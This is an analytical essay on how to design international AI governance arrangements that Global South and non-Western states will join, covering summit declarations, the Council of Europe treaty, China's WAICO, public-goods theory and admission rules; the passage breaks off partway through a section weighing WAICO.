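# Designing international AI governance that non-Western states will join: confidence-building measures, inclusion and growth in membership

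## Who makes international rules for AI, and who is outside them

International AI governance is the set of principles, agreements and organisations through which states try to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI only in 2019, and small groups of mainly Western states wrote many of the best-known texts that followed.

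AI crosses borders easily, since a company can serve users in a hundred countries from data centres in one. Only a few states and companies can build the most capable systems, but those systems affect almost every state, whether by improving medical diagnosis or by enabling new attacks on its banks. Anyone designing an arrangement for most of the world's states has to deal with this mismatch.

Policymakers call those systems frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments used much the same definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) and agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, up to the end of 2024, only a small number of nations and large technology companies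 had the money and data to develop such models. It cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany together. Hardware is similarly concentrated, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) puts Africa's share of the world's most powerful supercomputers at less than 1%. A government in Nairobi or Lima can regulate how local hospitals use a foreign model, but it has little influence over how the developer trained and tested it.

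Kenya and Peru belong to what diplomats call the Global South, the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some authors prefer the term "Global Majority". These states have very different interests in AI, from India, which wants to lead in the technology, to small island states that will import all of it. China often negotiates alongside developing states at the United Nations (UN) as part of "the G77 and China", although Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models.

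### The main texts and the states behind them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. Under these principles, governments and developers should promote trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. A month later, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text (OECD, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). By 2024, the OECD text had 47 adherents, including Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine (Natorski, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

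In 2023, through the Hiroshima process, the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), with the European Union (EU) taking part, agreed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. A Friends Group of 54 states and the EU now supports the process. Natorski lists India, Kenya, Laos, Nigeria and Vietnam among its members, but these countries joined after the G7 had written the text.

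The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Its members drafted the treaty with the EU, observer states including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, and six other states: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. No African state took part, and neither did China or India, though the drafters hoped the treaty would become a global standard.

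The AI summits reached more countries. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on the safety of frontier AI. South Korea hosted the next in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration. A larger group signed a ministerial statement the next day (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China is not among the governments named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In Paris in February 2025, France widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and access for developing countries, but the United States and Britain did not sign the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025). India became the first host from the Global South when it held the summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

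| Summit text | Endorsed by | United States | China | African states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | 3 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | 7 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | 12 |

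Endorsements of the New Delhi declaration rose after the summit closed, from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's foreign ministry later listed 92 endorsers of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, including Russia and Iran, but 103 of the 193 UN member states are not on that list. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, are among those absent although they signed in Paris, so a government that joins one summit text does not necessarily join the next.

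### What "Western-led" means

A Western-led framework is an AI governance arrangement begun and mainly written by the United States, European states and their close allies. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima process are clear examples. The term describes who wrote a text and is a misleading guide to who supports it. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, Brazil adheres to the OECD principles, and India and Senegal belong to the OECD's partnership on AI.

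It also hides the part Asian allies played. A South Korean official chaired the OECD negotiations, although a government representative told Natorski that the chair steered the talks towards a framework the United States could accept. Japan started the G7's work on AI in 2016. Western states also don't always act together. At the Paris summit, France and most EU states signed the statement alongside China and India, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Natorski attributes the refusal to the wording about "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

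The New Delhi declaration fits the label least, since India convened the summit and the text opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare for all. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which emphasizes national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI. About 40 states, mainly from the Global South, attended workshops on it. China's most ambitious step so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

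### How uneven participation is

In 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven major AI governance initiatives and found that seven states had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South. A report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, cites that count alongside one from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a survey of 40 countries by Chinese research institutes under Yi Zeng. Zeng also co-led the conference's report. Only six of the 40 countries had signed all five of what the report calls the key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the index's table, 15 of the 40 have no mark for any of the five.

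The same few governments probably do take part again and again, but the exact numbers are less reliable because of the five items they are based on. Two are the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Two more come from REAIM, a separate series of summits on military AI, so a state that cares about civilian safety but stays out of military talks scores badly. The last item counts attendance rather than signatures, at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that test advanced models.

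The index also records countries one by one, so seven of its 15 blank rows belong to EU members such as Sweden, Poland and Denmark, even though the EU itself joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts. New Zealand has no mark for Bletchley, although it joined four months before the index appeared. The sample includes only one African country, South Africa, and omits Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all signed at both Bletchley and Seoul. "Six out of 40" is therefore a poor estimate of the worldwide share.

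Even a flawless count of signatures would leave out much that a designer needs to know:

- **Why a state is absent.** A government may have refused to sign, received no invitation, or had no official free to follow the talks. Each calls for a different remedy.
- **Who wrote the text.** A founding drafter and a state that endorses the finished document by letter count the same.
- **What a state does outside the texts.** China has marks for two of the five items, yet its researchers wrote 28.8% of the AI safety papers in the index's 40 countries, slightly more than the American share of 28.1%.
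- **What changed afterwards.** A signature is no evidence that a ministry hired anyone, tested a model or altered a law.
- **How much a signature matters for the purpose.** A limit on training frontier models depends heavily on the United States and China. A network for reporting AI-enabled fraud would need far more states, most of which build no such models.

### Declarations, treaties and institutions

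Most of the texts so far are declarations, in which governments state shared aims or intentions without taking on legal duties. They appeal to governments largely because they are quick to negotiate and easy to sign. In the New Delhi text, an extreme case, the endorsing governments repeatedly "take note of" a charter, a platform or a set of guidelines, and they call nearly all of these voluntary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. Getting the United States, China, Russia and Iran to endorse the same text was a diplomatic achievement, but it was possible partly because the text requires little of them.

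A treaty is an agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. States usually consent in two steps, by signing and then ratifying, and many constitutions give parliament a say in ratification. A signatory that never ratifies does not take on the treaty's main obligations, so counting signatures can overstate how many states are bound. Governments tend to negotiate more warily when the result will bind them. During the talks on the Council of Europe convention, the United States asked to hold the most sensitive stage behind closed doors because it did not want states' positions to become public.

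An institution is a standing body with members, procedures and usually a staff and budget, so it can keep acting after its founding conference ends. It can be based on a treaty or a less formal arrangement. An institution is not necessarily stable, as the Global Partnership on AI shows. Fourteen states and the EU launched it in 2020 to support joint research and policy work. It grew to 29 members, but Natorski describes an unclear mandate, uncertain funding and dominance by France and Canada. In 2024 it combined with the OECD's AI work, and it has since reached 46 members, with Malta and Saudi Arabia the latest to join.

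The three forms combine in practice. The OECD principles are not legally binding, but a permanent secretariat keeps them up to date, so they last longer than a typical summit text. A treaty with no body to look after it may be less useful than these principles.

### Clubs and universal forums

A club restricts its membership and gives members benefits that outsiders do not get. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes comes close, since its members test models jointly and learn from one another's methods. A universal forum is open to every state on formally equal terms, such as the UN General Assembly or the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Several arrangements fall between the two. The G7, for example, keeps its core membership closed and lets other states into an outer circle of friends, who can support the Hiroshima code but did not write it.

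States are formally equal in a universal forum, but some governments can send more diplomats than others and keep them on a subject for longer. Such forums can still produce agreement. All members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, despite strong opposition from Russia and Iran during the negotiations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution promoted by the United States and another promoted by China, both without a vote.

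The choice between the two is often described as one between depth, meaning how much an agreement requires its members to change, and breadth, meaning how many states belong to it. Kerry and colleagues argue that economic and security allies can cooperate most deeply on AI, while wider groups will find only narrow common ground. They would keep many overlapping forums and consider a central body premature. The World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the UN. It argues that developing countries otherwise have to accept standards set by others, and that a regulatory gap in any one country can endanger all.

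Experience so far only partly supports the argument for small groups. The New Delhi declaration has many signatories and commits them to little, as Kerry and colleagues would expect. But the G7 and the OECD, which are small groups of like-minded states, also chose voluntary texts. A small membership makes a demanding agreement easier to reach without making governments want one.

### The choices a designer faces

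The design of an agreement depends on its purpose, so a designer has to begin by working out which states the agreement needs and what each of them wants from it. The answers shape the membership rule, which can admit every state that wants to join, set conditions, or leave the decision to existing members. Rival states rarely start by limiting what they build. They are more likely to accept confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps to share information or restrain their conduct so that other states misread them less. One example is a permanent channel between named officials for warning other states of a serious AI accident. Military AI needs separate thought because governments that will discuss civilian accidents may say nothing about their weapons.

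States also have to gain something by joining, and for many of them access to computing power or trained staff will count for more than another set of principles. Poorer and smaller members will ask for a say in decisions as well as a seat. If there are only a few founders, they need a procedure for admitting later members (accession), and they should settle it before the early members grow attached to their privileges. Commitments that matter also need verification, meaning agreed ways to check whether members keep them. WAICO, the OECD and the UN bodies already have overlapping members and different patrons, so any new arrangement will have to decide which of them to work with and on what terms.

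## Working out which states an agreement needs and what they want

To work out which states must join an agreement, its designer needs a goal more specific than "AI safety", one that names a single outcome, such as that nobody publishes a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The designer can then ask which states could bring that outcome about, which could block it, and how soon. A state belongs among the founders if the agreement would fail unless that state joined at the start. Many other states may be very important but can still join later.

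### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. For a long time they assumed that the amount of such a good was simply the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution or the largest. In 2007 the economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied the same distinction to states. If xᵢ is the effort that state i makes, the three rules look like this:

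| What the good depends on | Amount available | If four states contribute 9, 6, 4 and 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of contributions | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 20 | Slowing climate change |
| Weakest contributor | The smallest xᵢ | 1 | Eradicating smallpox |
| Best single effort | The largest xᵢ | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid |

A weakest-link agreement, which fails if any one state doesn't do its part, needs states that may be unable to do theirs without help, and richer members may have to pay for that help. Smallpox eradication is an example. The disease killed over a million people a year when the campaign began. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article from the time of the 2007 Bali climate talks, notes that the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. The disease could have spread again if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate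 his contacts. The article doubts that the campaign would have succeeded at the time of writing, because Somalia's government fell in 1991.

Climate change depends on total emissions, so a treaty doesn't need every state. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples of states it could omit. But it needs many large emitters, because even the United States and China were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem when Barrett was writing. The Kyoto Protocol set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without acting. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer penalised trade with states that stayed out, and nearly all of them joined. Anomaly adds that substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap while clean energy was not, so the design of the two treaties explains only part of the difference.

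Stopping an asteroid would take only one capable country, which would have strong reason to act alone. Other states could help with the cost, but their help wouldn't be necessary.

These rules identify the states that matter but not whether those states are willing to join. On AI, the states that matter most may be the least willing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and that those with the most interest have the least leverage.

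### Applying the test to four AI goals

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find all three patterns within AI safety. Common testing standards need contributions from many states, basic monitoring is only as good as the monitoring in the least careful country, and one research team's breakthrough could help everyone. The right membership for an agreement therefore depends on its goal.

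Biological design tools are AI models that help scientists design molecules or organisms, and a few could help someone design a weapon. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, uses them to show how one country that fails to stop a publication can defeat an agreement to prevent the release of dangerous tools. She notes that the tools need comparatively little computing power, so many countries may already have the resources to build harmful ones.

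This is a weakest-link problem, but only among states where somebody can build or publish such a tool. Protection equals the smallest effort made by any of those states. The founders should include the states with the leading laboratories in AI and biology, and those that host the main websites where researchers share models. A state with no such research can join later, provided it does so before anybody there can build or publish such a tool.

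That deadline moves closer as computing gets cheaper and open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve. A state that joins late can't recall models already released, because copies stay on people's computers. If some capable states refuse to join, the founders will need a second barrier, such as checks by the companies that make synthetic DNA.

**Slowing frontier training** fits Barrett's separate category of "mutual restraint", in which states agree what they ought not to do, better than a simple sum. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt because they think AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their reasoning about membership is useful even to readers who doubt that. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company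 would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A halt therefore lasts about as long as the closest outsider needs to catch up, so that outsider is always the most valuable new member.

The United States and China must both join from the start. Scher and colleagues would give them the first seats on an executive council and ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Inspectors would also need to know where AI chips are, which gives leverage to states whose companies make chips or the machines that produce them, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but isn't a UN member, and China would object to its joining as a state, so the founders would need another legal arrangement for it.

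Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also predicts that a US–Chinese agreement would give other states a powerful incentive to sign. Both predictions rely on great-power influence, which may not work on a government that resents being told to stop by the two leading powers.

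The time available to recruit other states will probably shrink. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models while staying below the computation limit. An outsider can also start from a downloaded open-weight model instead of from scratch. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested that rules might have to cover all countries, particularly those with companies at the frontier.

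An agreement to share incident reports can work without any one state, and it becomes more useful as more states join, because each adds what it has seen. A small group of states with trained investigators can start one. The group would learn much more if the United States or China joined, because their developers receive reports of failures from users in many countries. States that mainly use foreign models can join once they have someone to collect reports.

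Open-weight models make those states more important. When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own machines and the model fails, the developer may never hear about it, and the local health ministry may be the only authority that does. Blomquist and colleagues note that any country can copy a good incident procedure without making it less useful to others, although the specialists who can apply it are scarce.

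**Widening access.** Much of what states mean by access is not a public good, because an hour of computing time that one university uses isn't available to another, and a supplier can refuse to sell. An agreement to widen access needs at least one supplier of whatever is missing and enough recipients to say what they will use. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a partnership with companies, modeled on Gavi, which brings vaccines to poor countries. Such a project could start with support from either the United States or China alone.

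A free release of a strong open-weight model comes close to a best single effort, since one company can serve users everywhere. As these models improve, computing power, electricity and trained staff become scarcer than the models themselves, and states that can supply them become more useful partners than states with frontier laboratories. But the same releases can add states to C(t), the group able to build dangerous biological tools. A designer who wants both wide access to AI and tight control of those tools will have to exclude the most dangerous capabilities from that access.

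### What the main groups of states want

Governments judge a proposal by more than its stated goal. The positions below come from their laws, declarations and investments, and are starting points for talks.

| Party | Safety and access | Sovereignty and data | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wants to keep its lead in frontier AI; controls exports of advanced chips | Rejects control of AI by international bodies; has usually favoured free data flows | Prefers voluntary norms to a ban on autonomous weapons |
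| China | Stresses wide use of AI and equal rights to develop it; offers training to developing states | Puts national sovereignty first; restricts exports of important data | Urges restraint by major powers while developing military AI |
| EU | Bans some uses and regulates high-risk ones; hopes its law will become a global benchmark | Defends its right to regulate; limits transfers of personal data to places with weaker protection | Excludes military systems from its AI Act |
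| India | Wants cheap access and a place among leading developers | Wary of global rules on data flows | Considers a treaty on autonomous weapons premature |
| Gulf states | Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want chips for large data centres | Want computing at home and ties with several powers | Differ from one government to another |
| ASEAN members | Prefer voluntary guidance and broad training | Want models in local languages; work with the United States, China and India at once | Want norms for AI in intelligence and cyber operations |
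| African Union members | Put farming, health and education first; want to help write global rules | Want states to control data generated on their territory | Want an assessment of AI's effects on peace and security |
| Small states | Need warnings and services they can't produce alone | Depend heavily on foreign providers | Caribbean states have called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons |

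ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Some of these rows group very different states together. Singapore, for example, is a small state with a long record in AI safety diplomacy, while a Pacific island state may have nobody who works on AI full time.

The table suggests why a proposal that covers only safety would struggle to attract the African Union or most small states. Blomquist and colleagues report that developing countries may see safety rules as slowing their growth, much as they saw limits on emissions. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. An AI agreement could likewise put the heaviest duties on states that host frontier developers and offer the others some form of benefit sharing.

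The United States and China are each the obstacle to the other joining an agreement, and their objections would remain even if a hundred other states signed. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. China, which emphasises sovereignty, would have a similar problem with foreign inspectors in its data centres.

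### Evidence from 1,041 policy documents

The most ambitious attempt to compare these positions comes from the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 documents from nine international bodies. The article names only eight, whose documents add up to all 1,041: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization, 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 71 from the G20 and 63 from the UN.

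*Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) covers the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD up to March 2024. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) covers APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 from 2015 to 2024. For both studies, the researchers used a language model to label themes in the documents, reviewed the results by hand, and mapped which bodies shared which themes. In the second study, they linked a theme to a forum if the forum's documents mentioned it at least eight times.

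All four forums in the second round emphasised ten themes, among them education, work, climate and gender equality. "AI risks" is not one of the ten, nor one of the five further themes that three of the forums share, though African Union documents mention it 19 times and G20 documents 14 times. A proposal about flood prediction or teaching would be closer to most of these forums' existing work than one about frontier AI. Turobov and colleagues recommend starting with such practical projects, on the theory that they build trust for harder subjects. They don't test whether cooperation on floods has ever led rivals to accept limits on a strategic technology.

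Turobov and colleagues' most useful finding for a designer is that states disagree about whether data should flow freely across borders. The African Union's 2022 data framework holds that a state should protect and control data generated in its internet infrastructure or passing through it. An ASEAN publication says the Global South is in "data poverty". G20 ministers, by contrast, declared in 2019 that data flows across borders raise productivity and innovation, and APEC documents express a similar view. Turobov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to economic position: countries with large technology companies gain from the world's data, while African governments fear they will supply data cheaply and buy back the finished products. They suggest narrow "data bridges" for purposes such as pandemic response and climate research, with most other data under national control. An incident-reporting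 agreement would be easier to join if it followed that advice and contained no general promise of free data flows.

The division is less clear between states than between forums. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, and Indonesia belongs to the G20 as well, so some governments appear on both sides. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join a declaration on digital trade and data at the G20's 2019 summit. A forum's text records what its members could agree to publish, which may differ from what each of them wants. Some of the evidence on ASEAN is also indirect, since a country can build models in its own languages and still let data leave the country.

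Turobov and colleagues go further and argue for "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same result. That may be true, but they compared documents and did not measure results. Under transparency, for instance, they count an African Union statement that AI should be ethical, safe and in line with African culture, though the statement gives nobody a right to an explanation. They also list Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay under APEC, but none of them is a member.

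The combined collection leans towards Western-led bodies, with the OECD and NATO supplying 49% of it. It also stops in 2024, so it misses an African declaration from Kigali and a communiqué from Addis Ababa, both listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), as well as India's summit and the founding of WAICO in 2026. The study is a good guide to the subjects and wording that regional forums favour, but a designer would still have to ask individual governments what they will accept before drafting.

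### The case for inviting the Global South early

Adan wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Her argument has six premises:

1. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and knowledge and digital resources become freely available.
2. Most agreements among a few states will therefore fail unless they eventually expand, and on some issues one missing country can defeat them.
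3. Governments that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and a text written without them may contain terms that they later refuse.
4. Excluded governments may turn to a rival coalition.
5. Countries of the Global South have expertise that the talks would otherwise lack.
6. People whom the rules affect have a moral claim to a say in them.

She concludes that rich countries should include many Global South states in a substantial share of the early talks, though she accepts that smaller meetings are sometimes appropriate.

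The first premise is strong. The second holds for biological design tools but less so for incident reports, which are useful even when many states don't take part. Together they show only that many states must join eventually. The argument for inviting them now rather than later rests mainly on the third premise, for which Adan's evidence is weak. She cites the failures of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011. Mistrust among excluded countries may have hurt both, but the investment talks collapsed after France, an OECD member, withdrew. The European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement, which Mexico and Morocco had helped to negotiate, after protests in Europe.

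An example she gives for the other side may support her argument better. The global minimum tax began in the OECD and the G20 and spread to more than 130 countries, which shows that a small group can write rules that others adopt. But many developing countries disliked how the OECD had run the process, and African states later persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a separate tax convention, so starting small also led to a competing forum.

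Events since 2023 are consistent with the fourth premise but do not prove it. Adan pointed to a new AI study group in BRICS, the group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and China and its partners have since founded WAICO. However, China had its own reasons to found WAICO, and governments that feel welcome elsewhere may still join it. ASEAN routinely works with every major power, which suggests that states invited into an agreement will often take part but seldom commit to it exclusively.

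On expertise, Adan mentions the workers in developing countries who gather and label training data, and AI problems that rich countries rarely face. In ASEAN countries, for example, about 117 million people work in very small businesses, and a rule that relies on a company's compliance department would miss most of them. The moral premise doesn't depend on any of this, and would hold even if broad talks were slower and produced a weaker text. However, it supports having a say in the rules more clearly than having a seat at every meeting.

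Governments that prefer small groups reply that more parties slow the talks and dilute the result. The New Delhi declaration, for example, has many endorsers and few commitments. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to be able to amend their agreement, so that it can keep up with the technology. Blomquist and colleagues worry that once everyone is responsible for AI safety, the few companies and states that build frontier systems may find it easier to avoid blame.

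The objection to consulting many states early has merit, and it is strongest when every participant can veto every clause. But a government can comment on a draft, or send a regional representative, without being able to block it. States can also have different duties. An agreement could specify which states must limit frontier training first, while others help write the rules on access and inspection. Early consultation would still take time, and in a crisis the United States and China might reasonably settle an emergency halt between themselves.

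The states drafting an agreement should show the permanent text to other states before settling it. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to a university cluster in Nairobi or São Paulo as well as to a frontier developer. A Kenyan or Brazilian negotiator would probably ask who would pay for the monitoring and whether researchers could still get computing time. Those questions would be easier to address while the text can still be changed.

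## Choosing the rule for who may join

Once drafters know which states they need, they have to write an admission rule that lets those states in. The rule can test an applicant's political values, its status as a state, or its capability and conduct. The choice of test also affects who negotiates everything else, because the admitted states do so. The test stated in the preamble can differ from the one used in the admission procedure, so a government thinking of joining should read the procedure first.

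### Shared political values

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention's purpose is to keep AI systems in line with human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). In the preamble (Romanian version: Council of Europe, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială*), the parties see value in extending their cooperation to other states that share the same values. No article defines those values or sets out how an applicant can prove that it holds them.

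The admission procedure relies on consent instead. The 46 members of the Council of Europe, the EU and the 11 other states that had helped to draft the text could sign at once. Every other state must wait until the convention is in force, which takes five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Council's Committee of Ministers may then invite the state to accede if all existing parties agree and the committee approves the invitation by a two-thirds majority. A single party can therefore keep an applicant out without giving a reason.

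Under these terms, 137 of the 193 UN members need an invitation, including China, India, Indonesia and every state in Africa. Eligibility to sign without one doesn't closely match a state's political values. Azerbaijan, whose president has ruled since 2003, can sign because it belongs to the Council of Europe, and Peru can sign because it took part in the drafting. Brazil and South Africa are democracies, but they have to wait for an invitation because they aren't Council of Europe members and didn't take part in the drafting.

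The G7 has no accession procedure. Its members admitted Russia in the 1990s and excluded it in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Other states can join only the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, so Indonesia's government could reasonably conclude that the G7 wants its endorsement more than its suggestions for the text.

These exclusions make it easier for the founders to agree. States whose courts already protect similar rights can agree that people should be able to challenge a decision made with AI, without first having to settle the role of courts. Shared values don't guarantee a strict text. The Council of Europe convention lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security and choose how to deal with private companies. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* lists the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States among the signatories, so the treaty did attract the country with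 the most frontier developers. But a limit on frontier training would also need China, which the treaty has no easy way to add.

### Sovereignty alone: the founding of WAICO

China's case against a values test dates from its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that draw ideological lines to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also calls on governments to give development and security equal weight and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue.

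Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On the same day, China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, list its principles as benefiting people, respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. None of these principles requires a particular kind of government.

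A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, has its headquarters in Shanghai, and aims to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

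AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names six signatories and counts 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, which adds up to 29 if China is counted separately. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, 38 states had signed, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

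| Date in 2026 | New signatories | States named in these reports |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 29 | Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |
| 30–31 July | 8 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |
| By 9 November | 1 | None |

The first row does not name ten African and five Asian signatories. By AsiaOne's count, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU's members did not sign in July. Nor did Mexico, Argentina or most of the rest of Latin America. None of these reports lists India, Japan or South Korea. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official delegations from 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference that followed, so many governments were interested enough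 to attend but did not join.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) records. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify and invited more countries to join. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that Guo called all 38 states founding members, so China had kept that title open to states that missed the ceremony. This is an easy way to encourage hesitant governments to sign quickly. Guo also said that WAICO was still in preparation and would concentrate on capacity building for the Global South.

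Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, adds that Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, which suggests China keeps the official record of who has joined. At least two states had therefore given final consent by late November.

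Chinese and Russian officials have described WAICO's aims much more fully than how it will work. Their announcements of the signing and the two approvals leave out its organs, voting rule, funding and the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) is one sentence long and approves the agreement without reproducing it. Even the evidence that membership is open comes from official invitations and descriptions of the design, so a government considering membership should ask Beijing for the text and check whether an accession clause lets existing members refuse an applicant.

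A rule based on sovereignty also shuts some parties out. Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, could hardly join as a state. The EU regulates AI for 27 countries but isn't a state, so it could join only if the agreement specifically allowed it. Still, the rule is attractive to governments because it makes clear that nobody will ask them to change their politics.

WAICO's broad membership probably limits agreement on rights more than on technical safety. Brazil and Iran, for example, are unlikely to agree on what counts as police abuse of AI. They could more easily agree to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, since that test works the same way in a democracy and a dictatorship.

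### The case for and against WAICO

WAICO's supporters can point to the 118 states that had no part in any of the seven major AI initiatives before it. These states could become founders of WAICO without persuading Western governments that they deserved a place. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the Shanghai conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a comment in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, also complains that developing countries are under-represented, and adds that governance is fragmented and falling behind the technology.

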